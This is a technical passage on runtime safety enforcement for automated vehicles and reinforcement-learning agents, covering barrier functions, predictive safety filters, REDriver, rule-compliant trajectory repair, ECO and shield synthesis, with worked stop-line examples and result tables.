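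The distance d alone would not work as h, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so the command does not appear in the rate of change of d. Limits on braking and steering can also leave the program with no solution. The h in the example avoids this because it already includes the braking limit.

A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the program break the condition in exchange for a large penalty. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) used one while a simulated robot learned to monitor an area. An STL rule required the robot to visit one of two moving chargers within every 90 time steps. The barrier function was roughly the time left minus the longest time the journey could take.

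The robot satisfied the rule in 99.56% of cases during training, and it satisfied a harder rule with three kinds of visit in 95.2%. Most failures were late arrivals, and there is a proven limit on how late the robot can be. It also earned less reward than an unconstrained robot because it had to keep leaving the area it was monitoring. The robot was a point that could immediately move in any direction. A car has to turn, so the method would need a more complicated barrier function to work on one.

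### Correcting a command with a backup plan

Finding a suitable h for a car among other vehicles is difficult. A predictive safety filter avoids the need for a formula by searching for a way to stay safe after each command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter plan a sequence of commands, u_0, u_1 and so on, by solving this problem:

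```
minimise     |u_model − u_0|
subject to   each state follows from the last under the vehicle model
             every state and command stays within its limits
             the last state lies in a known safe set
```

Only the first command counts towards the size of the correction. The others form a backup plan, which is there only to show that the car can still reach safety, for example by stopping before the line. If such a plan can follow the model's own command, the filter passes that command unchanged.

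For a car approaching the line at 10 m/s with a new command every 0.1 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s², the sequence must cover about 1.8 seconds. The filter lets the car hold its speed for another step if the line is at least 9.3 metres away, because the car travels one metre in that step and then needs 8.3 metres to stop. After that, the car must brake almost as hard as it can. The filter therefore intervenes later than the barrier function with γ = 1, but more abruptly. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that the command can fluctuate rapidly between the model's and the filter's at the edge of the permitted region.

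Sometimes the program finds no solution, even though it found one a step earlier. The car still has the backup plan from that step, much like the stopping plan that Pek and Althoff keep in reserve. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter solves the problem again with one step fewer instead of replaying that plan, so it still picks the command nearest the model's from those that lead to the safe set in time. If this continues until no steps remain, the car has reached the safe set and a simple controller can keep it there.

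A backup plan based on a poor vehicle model would be useless, because the car would not follow it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes treating model error either as a disturbance with a known maximum or as a probability distribution. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a probability distribution. Their filter surrounds the predicted path with a margin that widens with time, so that the true path stays inside it with a chosen probability. The filter tightens the limits on the plan to allow for this margin.

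Small errors can still leave the original optimization problem without a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second problem that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them and always has a solution. Solving it gradually brings the system back to states where the original filter works. The car may break a limit in the meantime, so the method helps the car recover from a failure but doesn't prevent one.

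Corrections can also change when a command takes effect. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, use a model of the car's motion to delay, suppress or insert cruise-control commands. In their example, the enforcer delays an acceleration command from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, by which time the gap ahead is long enough, and later suppresses another. It inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds, between two of the controller's regular decisions. This keeps the car more than 10 metres from the vehicle in front, assuming the vehicle in front holds a constant 50 km/h.

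### How REDriver moves a waypoint

A planned trajectory offers more to adjust than a single command. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), built for the open-source driving software Apollo, checks planned waypoints against Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic (STL). It changes waypoints before Apollo's control module turns them into commands. A second check can correct commands that are not part of the trajectory, such as switching on the fog lights.

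Sun and colleagues state the aim as a ratio to maximise:

```
 robustness value after − robustness value before
--------------------------------------------------
  change to trajectory + change to commands
```

A repair that raises the value by 4 with a change of 2 has a ratio of 2, while one that raises it by 6 with a change of 6 has a ratio of 1. The first repair has the higher ratio even if only the second removes the violation. REDriver therefore also has a threshold and tries to raise the value to it. It changes the quantity that affects the value most strongly, rather than searching for the repair with the best ratio.

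To find that quantity, REDriver needs a gradient, which measures how fast the value rises as each speed, position or other quantity increases. The usual robustness value depends on minimums and maximums, which are hard to differentiate because the result can switch abruptly from one quantity to another. REDriver replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation:

```
smoothed minimum  =  −(1/10) · ln( e^(−10·x₁) + e^(−10·x₂) + … )
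```

If a rule requires speeds above 5 m/s and four waypoints exceed this by 2.01, 1.13, 0.44 and 0.09 m/s, the true minimum margin is 0.09 m/s and the smoothed minimum is about 0.087 m/s. The gradient of the smoothed minimum is 0.97 for the slowest waypoint and 0.03 for the next slowest, so it depends almost entirely on the slowest.

In the paper's red-light example, the stop line is 44 metres ahead of the car, and the light will turn red by the time the car reaches it. The rule, simplified, requires a car within 2 metres of the line at a red light to slow almost to a standstill within three seconds.

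| Time | Planned position | Distance to line | Value up to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 44 m | 42 |
| 2 s | 13.34 m | 30.66 m | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 24.83 m | 19.17 m | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 35.85 m | 8.15 m | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 44.75 m | −0.75 m | 0 |

With a threshold of 10, REDriver picks the 6-second waypoint, the earliest at which robustness is too low. The formula includes both the distance to the line and the distance to the junction, which are equal here, so each has a gradient of 0.5. The gradient for speed is almost zero. REDriver divides the missing robustness by the distance gradient, which gives (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres, and moves the waypoint back by that amount, from 35.85 to 28.15 metres.

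This raises the value to 13.85, well above the threshold. Moving the car back increases both distances, but the calculation treats them as separate quantities, each responsible for half the improvement. A shift of 3.85 metres would have been enough, so the correction is twice as large as necessary. REDriver halves a step that lowers the value, but not one that overshoots the target.

The other waypoints stay where they were. The car would now cover 3.32 metres between 4 and 6 seconds and 16.6 metres between 6 and 8 seconds. Its average speeds would be about 1.7 and 8.3 m/s, compared with 5.5 and 4.5 m/s in the original plan. If the car stopped at the moved waypoint and then accelerated steadily to the next, it would need 8.3 m/s², more than most cars can manage, and would pass the red light at about 60 km/h.

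The last waypoint is still 0.75 metres past the line, so the repaired trajectory is still unlawful. The car would not normally drive all of it, because Apollo keeps producing new plans and REDriver checks each one. REDriver moves the waypoint to make the control module brake now. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how speed and position depend on each other, since including this would amount to rebuilding the planner. They prove that each change raises the plan's robustness value, but not that the car can follow the plan or will obey the rule.

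### REDriver's results on Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver with two versions of Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator, using scenes in which Apollo was known to break the law. They ran each experiment 100 times and counted a provision as "enforced" if the car passed it in more than half the runs, so the car could break an enforced provision in 49 of 100 runs. By this measure, REDriver enforced seven of the 14 listed provisions. The simulator lacked features needed for the other seven, such as working fog lights. The reported improvements of 30 to 56 percentage points are for the best threshold in each case.

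Three junction scenes show how much the threshold matters. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which Apollo 7.0 obeyed the law on traffic lights.

| Version | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| REDriver, threshold 0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| REDriver, threshold 0.6 | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| REDriver, threshold 0.9 | 99 | 96 | 42 |
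| REDriver, threshold 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo was too cautious and failed to drive on when the light was green. REDriver corrected this by moving the car forward, which a fallback that only brakes could not do. In heavy traffic at the T-junction, Apollo sometimes issued a stop command that took priority over the trajectory, so REDriver's changes had no effect.

Performance collapses at a threshold of 1.0 because many lawful trajectories have a robustness value of exactly 1, so REDriver treats them as close to a violation. At the single-direction junction, REDriver changed 3.6% of plans at a threshold of 0.9 and 42.6% at 1.0. A developer who had tested only up to 0.9 would have had no warning of the collapse.

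Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and less than 12 milliseconds at worst. This was 4.2% to 6.4% of the time Apollo took to produce the plan, so it added little delay.

The average change to a trajectory was less than a metre at every threshold tested. Sun and colleagues convert a change in speed into a distance by multiplying it by the time until the next waypoint, so a change of 2 m/s over 0.1 seconds counts as 0.2 metres. Even a small shift can matter if the waypoints are close together in time. If they are 0.1 seconds apart, moving one by half a metre changes the average speed on either side of it by 5 m/s.

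Sun and colleagues also note that journeys did not take longer, which they regard as evidence that REDriver did not force Apollo into a substantially different trajectory. But at the double-lined junction, with a threshold of 0.6, the average journey fell from 71 to 45 seconds. REDriver made about 32 small corrections per successful run there, and together they got the car to drive through a green light where it had previously hesitated.

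## Keeping the start of a plan and repairing the rest

REDriver can produce a plan that no car could drive, because it moves a waypoint without moving the ones around it. Lin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the plan unchanged up to a certain moment and recalculating the rest within the car's physical limits. Their program runs between the planner and the controls.

They give two reasons for repairing a plan instead of making a new one. Repair should take less computing time, and a car that keeps changing its whole plan can confuse the drivers around it.

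### The last moment to change course

The program first finds the time-to-violation, the first time step at which the plan breaks any rule. It then looks for the time-to-comply, the last step before the violation from which the car could still continue lawfully. If there is no such step, the program cannot repair the plan.

In the first stop-line example, the time-to-violation is 4 seconds, when the car reaches the line. The time-to-comply is just under 3.8 seconds, the last moment at which braking at 6 m/s² still stops the car in time. More than three quarters of the five-second plan could therefore stay unchanged.

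Finding the exact time-to-comply would require the program to consider every possible way of driving on from every step. Instead, it tries only a few extreme manoeuvres: full braking, full acceleration, full steering and holding the speed. The type of rule determines which of these it tries. *Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repairing using Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Lin and Althoff, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, uses binary search to find the latest workable step for each manoeuvre, repeatedly halving the range of candidate steps. The result can be earlier than the true time-to-comply, because an untried manoeuvre might have worked from a later step.

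One of Lin and Althoff's examples called for holding the speed to correct a violation. A car's plan had it brake abruptly for no good reason where two lanes merged, which broke the German rule against needless braking. The repair kept the first 0.4 seconds of the plan and then braked more gently.

### Choosing which part of the rule to satisfy

Most traffic rules can be obeyed in more than one way. The stop-line formula, for example, holds if, at every step, at least one of five statements is true.

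| Statement | Can the car make it true by driving differently? |
|---|---|
| The line was not in front of the car one step ago | No, it concerns the past |
| The line is still in front of the car | Yes, by stopping |
| No stop sign applies to the car | No |
| A working traffic light applies to the car | No |
| The car has already stood still at the line for three seconds | No, it concerns the past |

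The program picks among such statements with a satisfiability solver, which finds true and false values that make a logical formula true. The solver doesn't model how cars move, so a second program checks whether the car can carry out the answer. If it can't, the solver excludes that answer and finds another. Computer scientists call this combination satisfiability modulo theories.

The solver starts with the statement that seems easiest to change. Lin and colleagues measure this with their own kind of robustness value. They sample 1,500 states the car could reach from a given situation within about 1.6 seconds and count how many satisfy the statement. A statement that is false now has a value just below zero if it is true in nearly all the samples, and −1 if it is true in none. They do this sampling in advance, and during the drive a trained model estimates the values from quantities such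 as speed and distance to the line.

The stop-line test used a drone recording of a driver who crossed a stop line at a German intersection without stopping. Each time step lasted 0.2 seconds, and the violation came at step 15, or 3.0 seconds. "The line was not in front of the car one step ago" had a value of −0.001, while the other four statements had values between −0.968 and −1. The first value was probably close to zero because any car that keeps moving will soon pass the line.

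The solver therefore chose that statement first, but no manoeuvre can change the past, so its time-to-comply was minus infinity. The solver excluded it and returned "the line is still in front of the car" instead. This statement depends on the car's position along the road, so the program tried full braking and full acceleration. Braking worked as late as step 12, so the program kept the first 2.4 seconds of the recorded trajectory. The failed attempt took almost no time, since the solver takes an average of 30 microseconds per scene.

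### Finding a new ending

The program next computes the rule-compliant reachable set, which contains all the states the car can still reach without breaking the rule. It uses the method from Lercher and Althoff (2024), *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*. At each time step, the method finds the states the car could reach next with any acceleration it is capable of. It then removes those that would break the rule, so it doesn't waste time exploring what could follow from them.

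For example, suppose a repair to the first stop-line plan starts after three seconds, when the car has covered 21 metres and is travelling at 4 m/s. If the car can brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it will be between 22.3 and 26 metres along the road one second later. The rule excludes the positions beyond the stop line at 24 metres.

Computing the exact set would take too long, so the program computes one that is somewhat too large. The larger set is guaranteed to contain every lawful trajectory, but it may also contain states that no lawful trajectory passes through. Overestimating where other road users could be makes a car more cautious, but overestimating this set makes it less cautious, because a trajectory can stay inside the set and still break the rule.

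An optimiser then picks a corridor through the set and finds a comfortable trajectory inside it, with little acceleration or jerk. The program outputs this trajectory only if the monitor confirms that it follows the rule. In the recorded scene, the vehicle on the repaired trajectory began slowing down at 2.4 seconds and stopped before the line. The whole repair took 88 milliseconds.

This plan leaves the car standing at the line. Once the car has waited for three seconds, the last statement in the table is true, so the planner's next plan to cross the line passes the check without repair.

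### Repair against replanning

Lin and colleagues compared repair with two ways of replanning in 150 randomly selected scenes from drone recordings of German motorways and intersections. In each scene, a human driver had broken a rule, and the recorded trajectory was the plan to be corrected. Mixed-integer replanning builds the rules into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. Sampling-based replanning generates many smooth trajectories and checks them, starting with the best-scoring, until one passes.

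| Method | Multiple violations | Stop line | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, success rate | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Mixed-integer, success rate | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Sampling, success rate | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |
| Repair, time in one scene | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Mixed-integer, time in one scene | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
| Sampling, time in one scene | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |

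Repair took an average of 114 milliseconds over all 150 scenes, and more than 96% of repairs took less than 200 milliseconds. This is too slow for a controller that produces ten plans a second, but the program is written in Python and would run faster in C++.

The success rates for multiple violations are practically equal, since the difference of 0.8 percentage points is about one scene in a set of 150 or fewer. The larger differences partly reflect weaknesses of these replanners. The mixed-integer planner handles only simple shapes, so it replaced stop lines and the shared areas of junctions with larger polygons, which often left no lawful route. The sampling planner's cost function penalises hard braking, so the plans most likely to obey the rule came late in the queue. In the priority example, its first 270 candidates all failed, and it needed 5,508 to find one that passed.

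Replanning can also be made faster by first removing the irrelevant parts of a rule. Lercher and colleagues point out that their method for doing this works with any planner that accepts rules in temporal logic. If their speed-ups of 5.8 to 68 times carried over to the mixed-integer planner, its time would fall from 1,708 milliseconds to between 25 and 294.

### Why priority rules fail more often

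The priority rule forbids a car from entering a junction if doing so would endanger someone with the right of way. In Lin and colleagues' example, the violation came after 1.8 seconds and the time-to-comply was 1.0 seconds. In the repaired trajectory, the car stopped and let the other vehicle cross.

Some of the failures were unavoidable because the recorded driver was already in a position from which no lawful continuation existed. In others, a lawful trajectory may have existed, but the program failed to find it because of the coordinates it uses. It describes positions by their distance along the car's own path and their sideways offset from it. A crossing lane often meets that path at an angle, so the edge of the shared area doesn't line up with these coordinates. To avoid losing lawful states, the program includes part of the forbidden area in the reachable set. The optimiser can then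 route the car through that part, and the monitor rejects the result. The mixed-integer planner instead enlarges the forbidden area, which loses lawful routes.

Repair can also fail because the program assumes other drivers will not react. Wang, Lin and Althoff (2024), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Repair in Compliance with Formalized Traffic Rules*, added a prediction of how those drivers would respond to each possible repair. In variations of two simulated scenes, this raised the share of successful repairs from 91.6% to 97.2%.

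In one of those scenes, another car was approaching from the right and had the right of way. The original method repaired the plan by braking. The new method had the car accelerate into the junction, based on a prediction that the other driver would slow down. This satisfied the formula, but many people would call it taking someone else's right of way. It also depends on a guess about how selfish the other driver is. When the simulated driver was more selfish than assumed, the car had to abandon the manoeuvre and brake.

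*CARVE* (Wang, 2026) takes a stricter approach to the same problem. Its program can include a limited request for another driver to slow down, but never a request to a driver with priority. Wang tested it on 589 recorded conflicts in which the first plan broke a rule about gaps between vehicles. Changing only the automated car's part of the manoeuvre resolved 35.8% of them, and allowing requests raised this to 98.6%. Wang selected these conflicts because people had resolved them on the road, so the rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. If the other driver ignores the request, the car needs another plan.

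### Sound, but incomplete

Lin and colleagues' method is sound because the monitor checks every repaired trajectory before the program outputs it. But like any check against a single forecast, this one can fail if another driver does something unexpected.

The method can also miss a repair that exists, both because the reachable sets are oversized and because the program simplifies the rules. It replaces "at every step, A or B" with "A at every step, or B at every step", which is easier to solve but stricter.

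Suppose a car has stood at a stop line for 2.5 seconds and the planner's next plan has it set off immediately. The smallest lawful change would be to wait another half second and then go. The solver can't find this repair because the line is still ahead of the car during the wait and the stop is complete only afterwards, so neither condition holds for the whole plan. Instead, it keeps the car behind the line for the rest of the plan. This does little harm, because half a second later a new plan to cross the line will satisfy the rule. A missed repair would matter more at a junction where the car has only one chance to get out of the way.

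If the solver finds no solution, the car needs a fallback, such as a stopping plan prepared in advance. Lin and colleagues write in their conclusion that the method ensures compliance with any formalised rule "provided a feasible solution exists". This claim is too strong, since they acknowledge elsewhere that the method can miss a feasible solution.

### Starting the repair late or early

Starting the repair at the time-to-comply keeps as much of the plan as possible. It also gives the problem time to disappear, for instance if the other car clears the junction. But the correction is more abrupt. In the first stop-line example, the later the repair starts, the harder the car must brake to stop exactly at the line.

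| Repair starts after | Speed at that moment | Distance to the line | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 24 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 2 s | 6 m/s | 8 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 4 m/s | 3 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 3 m/s | 1.25 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 3.8 s | 2.4 m/s | 0.5 m | 6 m/s² |

Delaying the repair by three seconds adds little braking, and nearly all the increase comes from the last 0.8 seconds of delay. Starting at the latest possible moment also leaves no safety margin. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it stops a quarter of a metre over the line, whereas a repair that started after three seconds would still stop it before the line.

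Developers can start the repair at an intermediate time by assuming a lower braking limit when they calculate the time-to-comply. Lin and colleagues suggest this as a way to improve the repaired trajectory. In this example, a limit of 3 m/s² would move the start of the repair from 3.8 to 3.3 seconds and halve the peak braking.

Lin and colleagues also tested a version that always starts the repair at step 0. The jerk cost is the sum of the jerk over the whole trajectory.

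| Rule broken | Mean time, late start | Mean time, start at step 0 | Jerk cost, late start | Jerk cost, start at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple violations | 120 ms | 179 ms | 123.7 | 160.9 |
| Stop line | 91 ms | 115 ms | 90.6 | 102.2 |
| Priority | 181 ms | 117 ms | 34.1 | 27.2 |

Starting the repair early produced a rougher ride in two of the three cases. This is surprising because a program that can change the whole plan could also produce the same plan as the late repair. The difference may come from the choice of corridor or from the cost function, which differs from the jerk cost in the table. Only in the priority case did more room lead to a smoother correction, as expected, and Lin and colleagues do not consider that difference significant.

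A repair that starts at step 0 is a new plan made with the same tools, so comparing its computing time with that of a later repair shows how much time keeping the start saves. Keeping the start saved 59 and 24 milliseconds in the first two cases. It added 64 milliseconds in the priority case, where few lawful options remain and the search for the time-to-comply takes longer. These differences are small beside the gap of more than a second between repair and the other planners in two of the three examples. When Lin and colleagues replaced the reachable sets with a random search, the mean times for the first two cases rose to 428 and 492 milliseconds, and the priority cases consistently exceeded the one-second limit. Most of the method's speed therefore seems to come from the reachable sets rather than from keeping the start.

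All these figures are for single plans. On the road, the planner will have produced several new plans before a repair that begins in 2.4 seconds takes effect. If one of them is lawful, the car can follow it without the repair. If they all repeat the violation, the repair begins at the last moment the assumed braking limit allows.

### Tests in a simulator and on a real car

Lin and colleagues also ran the method in CARLA, using a base planner that combined reachable sets with optimisation and considered only a few traffic rules, such as speed limits and traffic lights. It made a new three-second plan every second. At a stop line, the planner kept producing plans that broke the stopping rule, but successive repairs held the car there for the required three seconds. In another scene, the repairs made the car give way to oncoming traffic before turning left.

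The real vehicle was EDGAR, a Volkswagen van that the Technical University of Munich equipped for research. Its planner, which did not consider formalised traffic rules, came from CommonRoad, the same group's set of planning tools, and ran within Autoware, an open-source driving system. With repair, the van stopped at a painted line but waited about five seconds instead of three, because the sensor software slowed the cycle of planning, checking and repairing. The test shows that the method can run on a car, but a single manoeuvre can't establish a success rate.

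None of the plans in these tests came from a learned controller. The recorded human trajectories are perhaps the closest substitute, since driving models learn from them. But a human trajectory is always physically possible, because somebody drove it. Lin and colleagues' method assumes that the part of the plan it keeps is drivable and free of collisions, which may not be true of a learned controller's plan.

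### Keeping the end instead

In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) measured how often learned plans are physically implausible. In one set of simulated scenes, 44% of the waypoints from VaVAM, a learned driving model, broke at least one limit on acceleration, jerk or turning. For UniAD, used here as a planner, the figure was 16%.

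For VaVAM, most of these faults were in the middle of the plan. The share of waypoints at which the car would have overlapped another road user rose from 1.2% at the first waypoint to 8.2% at 2.5 seconds, then fell to 3.5% at the last. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the last waypoint and recalculate the ones before it. Their method, Endpoint-Constrained Optimization (ECO), solves this problem:

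```
minimise     3 · unevenness  +  8 · sharp turns  +  0.05 · distance from the model's plan
subject to   the last waypoint stays where the model put it
```

The calculation also includes the car's present position and two recent ones, so that the new plan continues smoothly from the car's recent motion. To measure unevenness, ECO squares the change in distance travelled from each step to the next and adds the squares. For example, a braking car's waypoints might be 9, 18, 20, 24 and 25 metres ahead. It would cover 9, 9, 2, 4 and 1 metres in successive seconds, so the changes are 0, −7, 2 and −3, and the unevenness is 62. The original stop-line plan, with waypoints at 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 metres, scores 16. ECO would move the uneven plan towards the smooth one, but both end at 25 metres, one metre over the line.

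Zhang and colleagues tested ECO on five learned planners in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recorded drives. The overall score combines route completion with collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Higher is better for both measures in the table.

| Planner | Overall score alone | Overall score with ECO | Collision avoidance alone | Collision avoidance with ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
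| VaVAM | 18.1 | 31.0 | 52 | 54 |
| UniAD | 26.8 | 32.4 | 69 | 72 |
| LTF | 17.9 | 20.7 | 44 | 38 |
| VAD | 15.7 | 17.4 | 55 | 52 |
| DrivoR | 34.6 | 36.2 | 63 | 62 |

All five overall scores rose, but three of the planners became worse at avoiding collisions. Much of VaVAM's large gain probably comes from its comfort score, which rose from 14 to 97. Smoother plans also helped in AlpaSim, a simulator that does not score comfort. VaVAM's score there rose from 11.0 to 24.5, and the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, though it left the road in slightly more scenes (29.7%, up from 28.0%). DiffusionDrive, another learned planner, improved on every measure. But replacing AlpaSim's standard controller with a simpler one raised VaVAM's score to 32.8 without ECO, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the controller handles a rough plan.

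ECO scored higher when it kept the plan's endpoint fixed. On the same scenes as the 44% figure, VaVAM scored 23.1 alone, 39.6 with ECO and 34.4 with a version of ECO that could move the last waypoint. But the fixed endpoint also limits what ECO can correct. ECO added 36.2 points in HUGSIM's easy scenes and only 1.2 in the hard ones, some of which may have needed a different endpoint. Abouelazm and colleagues show a case where the endpoint itself was wrong. An instruction to go right came too early, while the road still bent left, and SparseDrive planned a path into the lane divider. ECO would smooth that path without changing where it ends.

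Lin and colleagues' method can change the end of a plan because a traffic rule often concerns where the car ends up, such as beyond a stop line or inside a junction. ECO corrects how the car gets there, and it ignores traffic rules and other road users. A developer could use both, running ECO first to give the repair method a drivable start. The rule check would have to come after ECO, because moving waypoints can create new violations, as VaVAM's extra departures from the road suggest. Neither group has tested this combination. ECO typically takes about 21 milliseconds, so with an average repair the two would add about 135 milliseconds to the model's own computing time.

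## Shields computed in advance from a model of the environment

Repair methods do most of their computing while the car is moving, so they must finish before the faulty part of the plan takes effect. A shield moves this work to the design stage. Engineers model the environment as a finite set of states, and a program works out which actions in each state leave the system able to satisfy the specification. During operation, the shield only has to look up the current state and allow or block actions accordingly.

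The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields to protect circuits that were too complex to verify in full. One of its examples is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate logic for sensors, timing and traffic flow, but the shield enforces only three rules. The two roads must never have a green light together, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red before the green light changes from one road to the other. A program generated this shield in a fraction of a second.

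Bloem and colleagues require a shield's output to always obey the rules. They also require the shield to interfere as little as possible, so it can't just keep both lights red. Minimal interference is difficult when a mistake has more than one possible correction. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield could turn both lights red or keep only the farm road green. Both options obey the rules, but they lead to different states, and the shield can't determine which one a correct controller would now be in. It therefore tracks both until a later output rules one out. The shield may depart from the controller's output for at most a fixed number of steps in a row. If the controller makes a second mistake during that period, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer minimises its changes. This design assumes that violations are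 rare, so it suits a nearly correct circuit better than a learned controller that repeats the same mistake across plans.

### Solving a game backwards

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning, where researchers call the learning program an agent.

To compute a shield, a program treats the model as a game. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses everything the system can't control, always trying to cause a violation. The program works backwards from the violations:

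1. Mark every state that violates the specification.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever action the system takes, the environment can respond by moving to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region. From any of them, the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in this region.

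Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, bringing the tank to 100 litres.

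A rule that depends on past events, such as the three-second minimum, adds states to the game because the program has to record how long the valve has been in its current position. The game for this small tank has 602 states.

### A stop line on a grid

The next example applies the same procedure to a car approaching a stop line. The car is d cells from the line and moves v cells per step, with a top speed of 4. At each step it can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, which changes v by +1, 0 or −1, and then it moves by the new v. It may stand on the line (d = 0) but not go past it.

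In the first round, the program marks the states from which even braking takes the car over the line in the next step. At speed 3, for example, braking still moves the car 2 cells, so the program marks speed 3 with distances of 0 and 1. In the second round, it marks speed 3 with a distance of 2, because braking leads to speed 2 with a distance of 0, which it marked in the first round.

| Speed | Distances marked in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Shortest safe distance |
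|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | None | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | None | None | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | None | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

The program marks nothing in the fourth round, so it stops. The last column follows the rule that a state is safe if d is at least v(v − 1)/2, the distance the car covers if it brakes at every step. The barrier function for the stop line in the earlier section measured the same kind of margin for continuous motion.

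Suppose the car is 4 cells from the line at speed 2. The shield forbids accelerating, because the car would then be 1 cell from the line at speed 3 and would need 3 cells to stop. Holding its speed leaves 2 cells at speed 2, where it needs only 1 to stop, and braking leaves 3 cells at speed 1, where it needs none. The shield allows both of these actions and does not rank them.

### When braking can fail

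This shield assumes that the brakes always work. If the environment in the game could make any braking attempt fail, it could make them all fail. No moving car would then be safe, so the shield would never let the car set off. To avoid this, engineers can use a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible result of each action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield allows actions whose risk is within a chosen limit.

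Suppose each braking attempt fails one time in ten and leaves the speed unchanged. The risks for the car 4 cells from the line at speed 2 are as follows.

| Action now | Where it leaves the car | Risk of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 cells at speed 1 (90%) or 2 cells at speed 2 (10%) | 1.1% |
| Hold speed | 2 cells at speed 2 | 10.9% |
| Accelerate | 1 cell at speed 3 | 100% |

If the car holds its speed, it must start braking 2 cells from the line. The first attempt has a 10% chance of failing, which would put the car on the line at speed 2, too fast to stop. If the first attempt succeeds, the car crosses only if the next two both fail. The probability of crossing is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. If the car brakes at once instead, it ends up 2 cells from the line at speed 2 only if the first attempt fails. Otherwise, it crosses only if the next four attempts all fail.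 The probability of crossing is then 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.011. A 5% limit on this probability therefore rules out holding speed, which the earlier shield allowed.

If the car tries to brake and fails, it will be 2 cells from the line at speed 2, where even the safest action carries a 10.9% risk. No action there meets the limit, so the shield needs a rule for such cases. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that allows only the least risky actions when this happens.

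Engineers usually calculate the risk over a limited number of steps, such as those in one journey. Over unlimited time, a small risk that keeps recurring will eventually cause a violation, so a shield that calculated risk without a time limit would be nearly as strict as one that allows no risk.

### A limit on each action is not a limit on the total

Suppose the car comes to 20 stop lines on a journey and brakes from 4 cells away at speed 2 each time. Each decision carries a 1.1% risk of crossing the line, well within the 5% limit, but the chance of crossing at least one line during the journey is about 20%.

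*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter example, in which an agent has two chances to take a risk. Taking only one gives a total failure probability of 19%, which is within a limit of 20%. If the agent takes the first and survives, taking the second again carries a 19% risk of failure, so a shield that judges each action separately allows both. An agent that always takes both fails 27.1% of the time.

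*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this drawback but still favours judging each action by what can follow it. The article describes the alternative, counting risks the agent has already survived, as conservative and hard to compute.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that uses only what has happened so far cannot always enforce a limit on failure probability without interfering with agents that already meet it. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, one action always succeeds and another always fails, and the specification allows a failure probability of 50%. An agent that fails on only one side meets the limit, but an agent that fails on both sides exceeds it. When the agent is on the left and picks the failing action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks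 the action, it interferes with an agent that fails only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block the failing action on the right, which interferes with an agent that fails only there.

The group therefore offers several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths that chance did not send it down. It never blocks an agent that meets the limit, but it also allows the one that fails on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths, so it always keeps the total within the limit. In the experiments, however, it allowed no more actions than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

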